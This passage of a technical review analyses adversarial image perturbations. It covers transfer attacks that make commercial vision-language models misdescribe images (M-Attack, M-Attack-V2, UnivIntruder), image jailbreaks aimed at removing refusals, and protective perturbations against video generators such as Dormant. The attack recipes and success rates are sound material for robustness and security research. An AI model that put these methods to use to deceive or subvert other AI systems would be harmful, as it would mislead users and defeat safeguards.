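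In a real system no direction is completely unused, but many may vary too little for training to determine their weights. This would explain why sharing an encoder didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues, why some transfer remained between models with the same starting weights, and why it faded with further training. It would also explain why image matching beat caption matching in AttackVLM. The explanation is still a conjecture because none of these studies compared feature matching with an attack on the language model's output using the same surrogates, images and scoring.

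When the tested system has a different encoder, the attacker also needs both encoders to make similar errors on the same pixels. This resembles transfer between classifiers, where untargeted errors transfer far more readily than targeted ones. The untargeted results on Bard and GPT-4V, 22 and 45 per cent, are consistent with this. In these early tests, the best evidence that targeted feature matching transfers across different encoders was AttackVLM's modest rises on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Later attacks such as M-Attack made image matching considerably stronger.

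The positive and negative results are compatible because the attacks had different goals. Dong and colleagues wanted a chatbot to misdescribe a picture, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted models to drop their refusals. Feature matching can make a model respond as if it had received another picture. If no ordinary picture would make the model comply with a request, matching one won't either. That limitation matters much less for making a model misdescribe content, or for protecting a photograph against a generator that takes in CLIP features, as some image-to-video models do.

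### Scaling the surrogates

Two methods from 2025 tested how well CLIP alone works as a surrogate. Both computed universal perturbations, which are single patterns that work on many different images. X-Transfer, by Huang and co-workers, draws on a large pool of CLIP encoders. Optimising on all of them at every step would take a lot of computation, so the method repeatedly selects a small subset of suitable ones, which Huang and co-workers call surrogate scaling. They report that one such pattern can fool a range of CLIP encoders, and vision-language models built on them, across different images and tasks. A large pool evidently helps to find weaknesses that CLIP encoders share, but fooling CLIP encoders is weaker evidence that a pattern would fool encoders trained in other ways.

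UnivIntruder, by Xu and co-workers, makes targeted, universal perturbations using a single public CLIP model, public images and a text description of the target class. The paper reports success rates of up to 85 per cent on ImageNet classifiers and up to 80 per cent on commercial models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, without any queries during optimisation. These are best cases, but they are far above the rates that targeted attacks from a single ImageNet classifier achieved in 2016. UnivIntruder used only one surrogate, so adding encoders can't explain all of the improvement. Much of it must come from what the attacker optimises and over how many images.

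## 2024 and 2025: one method in full, against unseen video generators

A diffusion system passes a photograph through several networks, and the early protective perturbations mostly targeted one stage of that process. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) proposed PhotoGuard in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. It has two versions. One runs the whole editing model f and, in the notation of *MIRAGE* (2026), minimises ‖f(x + δ) − y‖², where y is a picture the owner chooses, such as an all-black one. This takes a lot of computation because it requires gradients through the entire diffusion process. The other version needs less computation. It targets only the VAE encoding and, as *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes it, moves the photograph's latent towards that of a blank picture.

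Glaze, a tool for artists, also perturbs the VAE encoding. It moves a painting's features towards another art style, so that a model trained on the painting learns the wrong style. Anti-DreamBooth instead targets fine-tuning with DreamBooth, which trains a text-to-image model further on three to five photographs of a person until it can draw them in new settings. The perturbation has to keep the model's loss high after this training, so the optimiser alternates between training a surrogate on the perturbed photographs and updating the perturbation against it.

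VGMShield was an early protection against video generation. It perturbs an image to change its encodings in Stable Video Diffusion, an open image-to-video model with an image encoder and a video encoder. The targeted version moves these encodings towards those of another picture. According to *VGMShield* (2024), this version should be weaker against unknown generators because it was computed on Stable Video Diffusion's encoders, but it also disrupted videos from two commercial services, Gen-2 and Pika.

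Zhou and colleagues argue that these methods do too little against human animation, where the generator extracts features from the photograph and uses them to guide every frame. Their method, Dormant, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, perturbs several kinds of feature at once. It combines a CLIP encoder, an ensemble, momentum and EOT in one optimisation. They measured its effect on 22 generators.

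### The losses

Dormant's objective has five terms. E is the VAE encoder, C is CLIP's image encoder and R₁ to R₃ are three ReferenceNets, the networks that supply clothing, face and texture to the video denoiser.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖² | 10 |
| CLIP | ‖C(x + δ) − C(x)‖² | 10 |
| Detail | Σₖ ‖Rₖ(E(x + δ)) − Rₖ(E(x))‖² | 100 |
| Frames | Distances between generated frames and the photograph, and among the frames | 1 |
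| Visibility | max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − 0.1, 0) | −10 |

The optimiser maximises the weighted sum. The visibility term is zero until the perceptual distance passes 0.1, after which it reduces the sum. The weights alone don't show which term matters most, because the distances are measured in different spaces and can differ greatly in size.

The first three terms apply the untargeted feature-matching objective to three kinds of encoder. The VAE is a version of Stable Diffusion's VAE that its developers fine-tuned on a dataset with pictures of people to improve face reconstruction. The CLIP encoder comes from a model that generates variations of an image.

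The frame term requires a simulated animation. The owner can't know which movements someone will later give the person in the photograph, so Zhou and colleagues extract the pose from the photograph itself and repeat it five times. A perfect animation method would then return five identical frames that all match the photograph. With z̃ᶠ as the latent of generated frame f, and F = 5, the term is

(1/F) · Σ_f ‖z̃ᶠ − E(x)‖² + (2 / (F(F − 1))) · Σ_{f<f′} ‖z̃ᶠ − z̃ᶠ′‖²

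The left part is the average distance between the frames and the photograph, and raising it should make the person look wrong. The right part is the average distance between two frames, taken over all ten possible pairs, and raising it should make the video flicker.

Generating the frames in full at every step would need too much memory and time. Zhou and colleagues instead estimate them with a single run of the denoiser. They start from random noise zₜ, let the denoiser predict the noise n̂ in it, and solve the earlier mixing formula for the clean latent:

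z̃ = (zₜ − √(1 − āₜ) · n̂) / √āₜ

They draw t from the ten highest time steps, where a latent is almost pure noise. A single prediction from such a latent gives only a rough frame, so the term probably affects layout and colour more than fine detail.

The detail term also depends on the VAE, because the ReferenceNets receive E(x + δ), not the pixels. The frame term depends on it for the same reason, although CLIP features may also reach the denoiser. If a generator encodes photographs with an unrelated VAE, only the CLIP term can affect the generator directly, and only if it uses a CLIP image encoder.

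### One step of the optimisation

The run starts from random noise within the budget, which avoids the zero gradient of the untargeted feature terms at the unaltered photograph. Each step then does the following:

1. Draw one of five options at random and apply it to x + δ: Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, resizing to a random resolution and back, or no change.
2. Draw a time step and fresh noise for the five frames.
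3. Compute the weighted sum of the losses and its gradient with respect to δ.
4. Divide the gradient by the mean of its absolute values, and add the result to half of the running total: g ← 0.5 · g + ∇L / mean(|∇L|).
5. Move every pixel value by one step in the direction of the total's sign: δ ← δ + α · sign(g).
6. Clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.

After 200 steps, x + δ is the protected photograph.

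The original momentum method divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, while Zhou and colleagues note that they divide by the mean. This only avoids very small numbers and doesn't change the result. The mean is the sum divided by the number of pixel values, which is 786,432 for a 512 × 512 colour image, so every entry of the running total is larger by that factor and keeps its sign.

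The decay factor matters more. At 0.5, past gradients have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the newest gradient counts about as much as all the earlier ones together. If the gradients are independent, this reduces noise as much as a plain average of three would. In the earlier example of a pixel value whose gradient averages +0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the share of steps in the wrong direction would fall from 37 to about 28 per cent. Dormant draws only one transformation per step, so each update averages over transformations only through momentum, which also averages over the random time steps and noise of the frame term.

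### Results on eight animation methods

Zhou and colleagues used ten TikTok-style videos of different people. They protected the first frame of each video, took the poses from the remaining frames, and let eight animation methods recreate the video from the protected frame. All protections had a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps, except Glaze. Glaze is closed-source, so they could not set its budget exactly and ran it at its highest intensity. The comparison also included SDS, which attacks the denoising, and Mistv2, which is meant to hinder fine-tuning. Averaged over the eight methods, the results were:

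| Protection | FVD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 382 | 66 |
| VGMShield | 622 | 124 |
| Mistv2 | 687 | 121 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 832 | 148 |
| SDS | 900 | 134 |
| PhotoGuard | 913 | 125 |
| Glaze | 1,140 | 146 |
| Dormant | 1,213 | 228 |

(The paper prints identical values for SDS and Anti-DreamBooth on two of the eight methods, under all six of its metrics, so at least one of those two averages is probably wrong.)

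Dormant comes first on both measures, with a wide lead on FID and a narrow one on FVD. The comparison isn't entirely fair, despite the equal budget. Zhou and colleagues found that VGMShield, Mistv2 and Anti-DreamBooth changed the photographs less than the others did, so some of their weakness may come from smaller perturbations. Glaze, PhotoGuard and Dormant changed them about equally.

Of the earlier protections in the comparison, only VGMShield was made for video, and it raised FVD the least. Its one good result was against ControlNeXt, one of the eight animation methods, where it raised FVD by 525 points, compared with about 200 on average for the other seven. ControlNeXt is built on Stable Video Diffusion, whose encoders VGMShield attacks, so the result supports the idea that success depends on shared encoders.

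### How unseen were the eight methods?

Dormant had white-box access to part of three of the eight methods, although Zhou and colleagues describe their setting as fully black-box. The three ReferenceNets in its objective, which supply most of the person's appearance, come from Animate Anyone, MagicAnimate and MagicPose. The denoiser in the frame term comes from a public implementation of Animate Anyone.

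Their published scores allow a separate look at the other five:

| Measure | Protection | Three methods that supplied a ReferenceNet | Five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVD | None | 390 | 377 |
| FVD | Glaze | 1,121 | 1,151 |
| FVD | Dormant | 1,317 | 1,150 |
| FID | None | 63 | 67 |
| FID | Glaze | 145 | 147 |
| FID | Dormant | 219 | 234 |

On FVD, which compares videos as moving sequences, Dormant beats Glaze by almost 200 points on the three methods that supplied its surrogates but has no lead on the other five. This extra damage therefore seems to depend on access to the right ReferenceNet. On FID, which compares individual frames, Dormant's lead is as large on the other five methods as on the first three, so the damage to the person's appearance did transfer, at least to those five.

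However, they are fairly similar to the surrogates. Zhou and colleagues list two of the five, MusePose and Champ, among the methods that use a ReferenceNet. Animation methods also commonly start from Stable Diffusion's published weights, and those that do probably contain its VAE or a similar one. Attacking that encoder is then a white-box attack on one component of the generator, much like attacking LLaVA through CLIP. Glaze attacks only VAE features and does almost equally well on both groups, which fits this explanation.

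Zhou and colleagues asked 82 people to compare videos made from photographs protected by five different methods, and to pick the one whose facial features differed most from the original. Dormant received 74 per cent of the votes, SDS 10, Glaze 10, VGMShield 4 and PhotoGuard 2. The result is inconclusive because all the videos came from Animate Anyone, where Dormant had its greatest advantage. The question was also relative, so a vote for Dormant doesn't show that the person had become unrecognisable.

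GPT-4o judged the same videos and gave Dormant an average rank of 1.5 out of five, ahead of Glaze at 2.0. It ranked VGMShield third and SDS fourth, whereas people had preferred SDS to both Glaze and VGMShield. GPT-4o and the people agreed on which protections were best and worst.

The results for other kinds of footage also appear to come from Animate Anyone, because the scores for the TikTok videos are identical to its scores in the main comparison. Protection was weakest for fashion videos, where FVD rose by 452 points, from 329 to 781. It rose by 990 to 1,086 points on the other three sets of videos, one of which contains recorded talks. So the damage varies a lot with the material, even with white-box access to the detail encoder.

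### Eight more open generators

Pose-driven animation is a narrow use, so Zhou and colleagues also tested Dormant on four image-to-video models that take a text prompt or no instruction, and on four image editors. They kept the perturbation's objective the same for all eight.

| Generator | Type | FID, unprotected | FID, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIA | Video | 143 | 276 |
| I2VGen-XL | Video | 159 | 300 |
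| Stable Video Diffusion | Video | 125 | 321 |
| AnimateDiff | Video | 120 | 279 |
| SDEdit | Editor | 141 | 264 |
| LEDITS++ | Editor | 120 | 222 |
| DiffEdit | Editor | 180 | 376 |
| InstructPix2Pix | Editor | 156 | 276 |

FID roughly doubled on every model. None of these models supplied a ReferenceNet, so these results are better evidence of transfer than those on Animate Anyone. FID rose by 123 points even on SDEdit, where the noise added to the photograph weakens the perturbation.

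All eight are latent diffusion models, however, so they encode the photograph with a VAE. Two of them, AnimateDiff and PIA, add motion to existing text-to-image models. The results show that Dormant works on many models of this kind, but not which term of the objective was responsible. Zhou and colleagues report no results for other protections in this test, so perturbing the VAE alone might have worked as well.

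Generators with other architectures may respond differently. *IPV-Bench* (2026) compared five protection methods on four image-to-video models and found that protection did not transfer across architectures.

### Six commercial services

The commercial services are a stricter test because Zhou and colleagues had no access to their weights and could not deliberately choose matching surrogates. They doubled the budget to 32/255, which lets each colour value change by up to about an eighth of its range. Alongside FID, they measured the output's similarity to the original photograph using the cosine similarity of their DINO vectors.

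| Service | Type | FID, unprotected | FID, protected | DINO, unprotected | DINO, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viva | Video | 83 | 308 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Gen-2 | Video | 151 | 236 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| DreaMoving | Video | 139 | 216 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Ying | Video | 170 | 278 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| NovelAI | Editor | 187 | 244 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Scenario | Editor | 142 | 336 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The average FID rose from 145 to 270, but the increases varied widely. Viva's FID rose by 225 points and NovelAI's by 57. Viva and Scenario, which reproduced the unprotected photographs most faithfully, had the largest increases.

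The larger budget makes these numbers hard to compare with the others. Zhou and colleagues report no results at 16/255 for the services, so we can't calculate how much effect the attack loses between the open models and the services. They also didn't test photographs with random noise of the same size. They found elsewhere that noise, blur and compression degrade the videos made from ordinary photographs too. Uniform noise between −32 and +32 levels has a root-mean-square size of about 18 levels, which is plainly visible in smooth areas, and a generator may copy some of it into its output. Part of the rise in FID could therefore come from damage to the photograph rather than from misled encoders.

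Dormant did comparatively badly on Gen-2 and on its successor Gen-3, which is not in the table. In the failure cases Zhou and colleagues show, the person in the video no longer matches the photograph, but the video has little distortion and still looks realistic. They suggest that commercial models resist the perturbation because they have more parameters and better training data. Using a different encoder would also make a model resistant, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

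Whether such a video counts as a failure depends on the owner's aim. If nobody can recognise the person, the perturbation has protected the photograph even though the video looks good. But if the face has changed only slightly, viewers may still take it for the real person, and a clean video is more convincing than a distorted one. FID and DINO don't distinguish these outcomes. A face-recognition test would distinguish them better, but the reported metrics don't include one.

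### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Zhou and colleagues removed the VAE term, the feature terms (CLIP and detail together) and the frame term in turn. Each removal weakened the protection, and removing the feature terms weakened it most. They also replaced the CLIP encoder and the ReferenceNets with two other encoders, DINO and that of BLIP, and varied the budget and the number of steps. The reference values match those for Animate Anyone:

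| Setting | FVD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected photographs | 363 | 65 |
| Dormant as described | 1,364 | 245 |
| DINO and BLIP instead of CLIP and ReferenceNets | 1,080 | 154 |
| Budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255 | 1,158 | 241 |
| 50 steps instead of 200 | 1,522 | 273 |

With DINO and BLIP, the perturbation kept about 72 per cent of the rise in FVD but only half of the rise in FID. Glaze does better on both measures against this animation method, and Anti-DreamBooth does better on FID. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their feature extractors are better. ReferenceNets may well be better surrogates because they capture detail that DINO and BLIP discard, but the original ensemble also contained the ReferenceNet of Animate Anyone, the method under test, which the replacement removed. The drop may therefore be due as much to the loss of white-box access as to the quality of the encoders.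 Testing the original ensemble without Animate Anyone's ReferenceNet, but with the other two, would separate these explanations.

CLIP's own contribution is unknown because Zhou and colleagues always removed or replaced it together with the ReferenceNets. They also gave it a tenth of the ReferenceNets' weight. Dormant's success is therefore weak evidence that CLIP is a good surrogate for video generators.

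Halving the budget left FID almost unchanged and reduced the rise in FVD by about a fifth. An owner who worries about Animate Anyone in particular could therefore use a much less visible perturbation. For the commercial services, Zhou and colleagues used four times the halved budget, which suggests that they found those systems harder to affect.

The result for 50 steps is more surprising, since protection was better with a quarter of the computation. As the number of steps grew from 50 to 500, protection first fell and then recovered. Zhou and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the optimiser gets stuck at a poor local maximum and later escapes. The initial fall resembles that of the plain iterated attack on classifiers, which transferred less well with every added step, though momentum was supposed to prevent this.

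Another possible cause is that the random starting noise and the early steps push the perceptual distance above 0.1, and the visibility term then makes the perturbation less conspicuous, and perhaps weaker, over many steps. Comparing the perceptual distance after 50 and 200 steps would test this. With only ten photographs, some of the difference may also be chance. The main comparison used 200 steps for Dormant, so it probably doesn't show the method at its best.

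### Is there evidence for momentum or EOT here?

Zhou and colleagues use momentum to improve transfer and EOT to improve robustness to processing. They report a separate experiment only for momentum. In an appendix, they varied the decay factor and found that protection first improved and then declined as the factor grew. Their explanation is that a moderate factor steadies the updates, while a large one keeps the optimiser from finding new directions. They chose 0.5, within the range that worked well.

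Dong and colleagues had found that a decay factor near 1 worked best against classifiers, but their attack took only ten steps. In a run of 200 steps with a decay factor of 1, a new gradient at step 100 would make up about one per cent of the running total, so it would barely affect the perturbation. A smaller decay factor makes sense for a longer run, so the two findings don't conflict.

The experiment suggests that some momentum is better than very little. It doesn't show that momentum improves transfer, because the ablations appear to have used Animate Anyone, whose own ReferenceNet was among the surrogates. Momentum could improve the result on that model just by optimising the surrogate losses better. One could test transfer by running Dormant with and without momentum and comparing the gain on the three methods that supplied ReferenceNets with the gain on the other five.

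Zhou and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates the effect of EOT. They tested the protected photographs against three of the transformations sampled during optimisation and two that were not (median blur and reduced colour depth). The protection weakened but did not disappear, although a diffusion-based purifier removed most of it. Every photograph had been optimised with the transformations switched on, so it is unknown how much of this robustness came from EOT.

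Momentum and EOT may each have effects beyond their intended purpose. Random resizing improved transfer between classifiers, so the resizing in Dormant's EOT step may also improve transfer to unseen generators, particularly those that rescale the photograph before encoding it. Momentum averages gradients over successive transformations, so it may contribute to robustness. Separating their effects would require an experiment with four versions (neither addition, each alone, and both), tested on unprocessed and processed photographs and on generators that share no network with the surrogates.

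## 2025 and 2026: vision-language models and the problem of unstable gradients

By 2025, image matching was the usual objective for targeted attacks on vision-language models, but it rarely worked on commercial ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, ran AttackVLM against GPT-4o on 100 images with a budget of 16/255 and succeeded on 2 per cent. A targeted version of the attack from the Bard study succeeded on 9 per cent.

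### Failed perturbations lacked detail

Li and colleagues found that the pixel changes in failed perturbations followed a nearly uniform distribution, with no emphasis on any part of the picture. The tested models often described these images as "blurry" or "abstract". Such vague answers made up 6 per cent of AttackVLM's failures on GPT-4o, but about three quarters of the Bard attack's failures on Gemini 2.0. Li and colleagues concluded that a perturbation needs to contain recognisable details of the target as well as bring the image's vector close to the target's.

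Their method, M-Attack, adds those details by matching crops. At each step it cuts a random crop covering 50 to 100 per cent of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size and compares it with a random crop of the target picture x*:

maximise (1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop′(x*)) )

The sum runs over m = 3 CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The attack takes 300 sign steps without momentum. It is a form of EOT with one random crop per step, except that it also transforms the target. Each crop has to resemble the target by itself, so the perturbation can't depend on one faint pattern spread across the whole image.

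Matching whole images gave the highest similarity between the full images on the surrogates, but the lowest success on the commercial models. This is the same overfitting that researchers had seen with classifiers. Cropping the perturbed image accounted for most of the improvement, while cropping the target added little. Random rotation and shifting also worked fairly well, but random colour changes did not. Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40 per cent.

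To judge an attack, Li and colleagues had the tested model describe both the perturbed image and the target picture. A language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each target by hand with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o check which keywords appeared in the description of the perturbed image.

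| Tested model | Attack success rate | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |

The rates above 90 per cent hold only for OpenAI's models under a lenient judging rule. They are still far higher than those of earlier targeted attacks. The gain can't be due to larger perturbations, because M-Attack changed each pixel value by about 8 levels on average, while the Bard attack changed it by about 15.

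### Why successive crops disagree

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients differ greatly between overlapping crops of the same image, and built a successor, M-Attack-V2. They took two random crops, kept the target fixed and compared the gradients in the region that the crops shared. When the overlap was below 80 per cent of the crops' combined area, the cosine similarity between the gradients was under 0.1. In an M-Attack run, where the target crop also changes, the similarity was close to zero.

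The gradients are unstable mainly because vision transformers cut an image along a fixed grid. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the crop moves three pixels to the right, every patch loses three columns of pixels on one side and gains three on the other. Self-attention, which lets each patch use information from all the others, spreads these changes through the whole network. Enlarging each crop to full size makes the mismatch worse because it moves the grid by different amounts in different parts of the picture. The gradients are also concentrated in narrow spikes, so two similar patterns a few pixels apart hardly overlap. A ResNet-50, which slides the same filters across the image, gave consistent gradients when the crops overlapped heavily.

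Cropping the target causes a different problem because it changes the vector that the attack optimizes towards, whereas cropping the perturbed image changes the view from which the attack computes its gradient. If the target is a child eating cake and one crop leaves out the cake, that step pulls the perturbed image towards an image without cake.

A cosine near zero can still be well above chance, as with the gradients of different classifiers, and M-Attack could hardly have worked if successive steps shared no direction at all. But most of each step is useful only for one particular crop.

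### Averaging over crops, and its limit

M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K crops at every step, with K = 10 by default. Write gₖ for the gradient from crop k, μ for the average gradient over all possible crops, and dₖ = gₖ − μ for the deviation of one crop. Let σ² be the average squared length of a deviation. Let ρσ² be the average dot product of two different deviations, so ρ measures how strongly the deviations agree. The error of the averaged gradient is (1/K) · Σₖ dₖ, and its expected squared length is

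(1/K²) · Σₖ Σₗ E[dₖ · dₗ]

This double sum has K terms that pair a crop with itself, each equal to σ², and K(K − 1) terms that pair two different crops, each equal to ρσ². The variance of the averaged gradient is therefore

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.05, this gives:

| Crops per step | σ²/K | ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
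| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0495 | 0.060 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first ten crops remove most of the noise, the next ninety remove much less, and no number of crops brings the variance below ρσ².

Zhao and colleagues define ρ slightly differently, as the average cosine between deviations, and give the formula as an upper bound. Their version also requires that long deviations be no more aligned with one another than short ones are. The second term is an error that the crops have in common, because the formula has already subtracted the useful direction, μ. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret this term as the useful direction that the crops share.

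This shared error, a positive ρ, has to come from something that all the crops in one step share, and the most obvious candidate is the target. In Zhao and colleagues' objective, every crop in a step is compared with the same randomly transformed target, so averaging over crops can't remove the noise from the target. Overlap alone doesn't cause the shared error, because ρ is zero when the attack draws every crop independently and nothing else varies, even if the crops share most of their pixels.

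M-Attack-V2 reduces that noise separately. It keeps at least 90 per cent of the target image when cropping, and adds two auxiliary images from a public collection with CLIP vectors similar to the target's. The attack matches all three images but gives the auxiliary ones less weight. Zhao and colleagues support this with a proof that the auxiliary vectors stay within a certain distance of the target's. However, the proof compares upper bounds on the drift of two methods, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee less actual drift.

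With these changes, the cosine between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2. A simple calculation suggests that averaging could explain most of this increase. If μ has a squared length of 0.025σ² and the deviations are unrelated, the expected cosine is about 0.025/(0.025 + 1) = 0.02 with one crop and 0.025/(0.025 + 0.1) = 0.2 with ten.

Using more crops also improved transfer modestly. Going from 5 to 40 crops raised the success rate from 62 to 70 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and from 60 to 70 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol. In the example with ρ = 0.05, the same change would cut the variance by more than two thirds, so noise between crops is only one obstacle to transfer. Another is the part of the gradient that comes from the surrogate's own weights.

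### Patch Momentum

Patch Momentum applies the same averaging across steps. It keeps a running average of the gradients,

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ, with β = 0.9

where gₜ is already an average over the crops of step t. The newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on. MI-FGSM also accumulates old gradients, but Zhao and colleagues emphasise that here each of them comes from different crops, and so from different positions of the patch grid.

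If the noise is independent from step to step, the variance of the running average is the variance of one gradient multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

Σ (1 − β)² · β²ˢ = (1 − β)/(1 + β) = 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.053

where s counts the steps back from the newest gradient. So the running average keeps about 5 per cent of the variance, as a plain average of 19 gradients would, but without computing any extra ones. It needs some time to reach this level, and after ten steps it still keeps about 11 per cent. Because the attack transforms the target afresh at each step, momentum can also reduce the noise that all the crops of one step share. In the example with ten crops, the variance would fall from 0.145 to about 0.008, well below the floor of 0.05 for crops alone.

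This calculation covers only random noise. The running average also includes stale gradients, which the attack computed on earlier versions of the image. At β = 0.9, the gradients are nine steps old on average. A pixel value whose gradients all agree moves by up to about 1.3 levels per step, so in nine steps it can use more than 11 levels of its 16-level budget. The running average then estimates an earlier direction, and its total error is the remaining noise plus the squared distance between that direction and the current one. If that squared distance were 3 per cent of a single gradient's variance, the total error would be 8 per cent instead of 5. A higher β reduces the noise but makes the gradients older. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the staleness and argue that neighbouring steps still mostly share a direction.

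M-Attack-V2 also changes the size of each step by using Adam, a standard training algorithm that divides the running average of each pixel value's gradients by their typical recent size. When the gradients are consistent, the pixel value moves by almost a full step. When they are pure noise, it typically moves by about 23 per cent of a full step (√0.053). The sign update would move it by the same amount in both cases.

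Zhao and colleagues compared three update rules, and kept the averaging over crops and the auxiliary targets in all of them:

| Update rule | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, no momentum | 98% | 90% | 46% |
| Sign, with MI-FGSM's momentum | 96% | 87% | 57% |
| Running average with Adam's scaling | 99% | 97% | 67% |

Adding momentum to the sign update helped on Claude but not on the other two models, where success was already high. Adam's scaling added 3 to 10 points, so part of Patch Momentum's benefit may come from better step sizes.

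### What each component contributed

Zhao and colleagues also removed components one at a time and tested on two of OpenAI's 2026 models:

| Removed component | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 68% |
| Averaging over crops | 44% | 57% |
| Averaging over crops and auxiliary targets | 32% | 49% |
| Patch Momentum | 46% | 70% |

Removing the averaging over crops lowered the result by 14 points on Luna and 11 on Astra. Removing the auxiliary targets as well lowered it by another 12 and 8. Momentum added 12 points on Luna and nothing on Astra. This fits the variance calculation, since ten crops per step leave less noise for momentum to remove, but the calculation doesn't explain why the two models differ.

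These differences are less certain than they appear, because the complete method's scores varied between experiments with the same nominal settings. On Luna it scored 58 per cent here but 76 per cent in the main comparison, and on Astra it scored 68 per cent here but 60 per cent in the main comparison. Zhao and colleagues used the models' default sampling, so the answers vary between runs, but this alone may not explain the 18-point gap on Luna. That gap is larger than the measured effect of any single component, and only the 26-point loss on Luna clearly exceeds it.

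### Results on models from late 2026

For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs of source and target images, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. They applied M-Attack's success rule, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs for every model below except Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Tested model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
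|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Most of the rates fell with the larger sample, so the results on 100 pairs probably overstate both attacks somewhat. M-Attack-V2 still led by 25 to 29 points on the GPT-6 models, much more than the sampling error for 1,000 pairs.

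Some of M-Attack-V2's advantage may have come from larger perturbations and more computation. It changed pixel values by about 10 levels on average, compared with 8 for M-Attack. By Zhao and colleagues' cost formula, a step with ten crops and two auxiliary images takes about 17 times as many operations per surrogate as a step of M-Attack. They report that 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 beat 500 steps of M-Attack, but those 100 steps require more than three times the computation.

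However, running the crops in parallel saves much of the extra time. A version with two crops took 24 seconds per image, compared with 22 for M-Attack, and raised success by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and by 6 on GPT-4o.

M-Attack-V2 succeeded much less often with a smaller perturbation budget. On the GPT-6 models, it succeeded on 44 to 51 per cent of images at 8/255 and 13 to 20 per cent at 4/255. Grok 4.7 was far more vulnerable, with success rates of 98 per cent at 8/255 and 57 per cent at 4/255.

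People can also detect some of these perturbations. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to pick out altered images, the participants recognised 42 per cent of those perturbed at 16/255 and wrongly suspected 2 per cent of the clean ones. At 8/255, they recognised 27 per cent and wrongly suspected 7 per cent.

### Other ways to find shared directions

Averaging over crops removes effects specific to one view of the image, and several other methods from the same period try to do the same for effects specific to one surrogate.

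Zhao and colleagues describe FOA-Attack as matching the vectors of individual patches as well as the summary vector of the whole image. This makes sense because vision-language models usually use the grid of patches. In the test with 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack scored 8 points higher than M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra and 7 higher on GPT-6.1 Sol, but 8 lower on GPT-6 Luna. It scored well below M-Attack-V2 on all three.

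VCP-Attack restricts the comparison to an encoder's strongest directions, those in which its vectors vary most. Across 1,000 reference images, eight CLIP-style encoders arranged the images similarly along their ten strongest directions, with an agreement of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.12 along the ten weakest directions and 0.01 along random ones. An attack confined to the strongest directions is therefore less likely to exploit a quirk of one encoder. This fits the earlier explanation that the image jailbreaks failed because the optimiser exploited directions that ordinary photographs hardly use.

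VCP-Attack also pulls the image towards a set of pictures of the target and pushes it away from pictures of the original subject. On seven open models, its average success rate was 94 per cent, compared with 72 for M-Attack and 71 for FOA-Attack. Removing the pictures of the original subject lowered the rate to 86 per cent, and using four surrogates instead of eight lowered it to 88. M-Attack used three surrogates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the strongest directions. The success rule was also different. A language model decided whether each description was closer to the target or to the original subject.

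Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, try to measure the surrogate's own contribution and subtract it. They optimise a second perturbation on an almost meaningless image, the average of all pictures in a dataset plus a little noise. This image has no clear content, so the perturbation should mostly reflect the surrogate's habits. They then apply it to the real photograph and compute a reference gradient r. If g is the ordinary gradient, the corrected one is

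g − b · ( max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖² ) · r

The fraction measures how far g points along r, and b sets how much of that component to remove, from none at b = 0 to all of it at b = 1.

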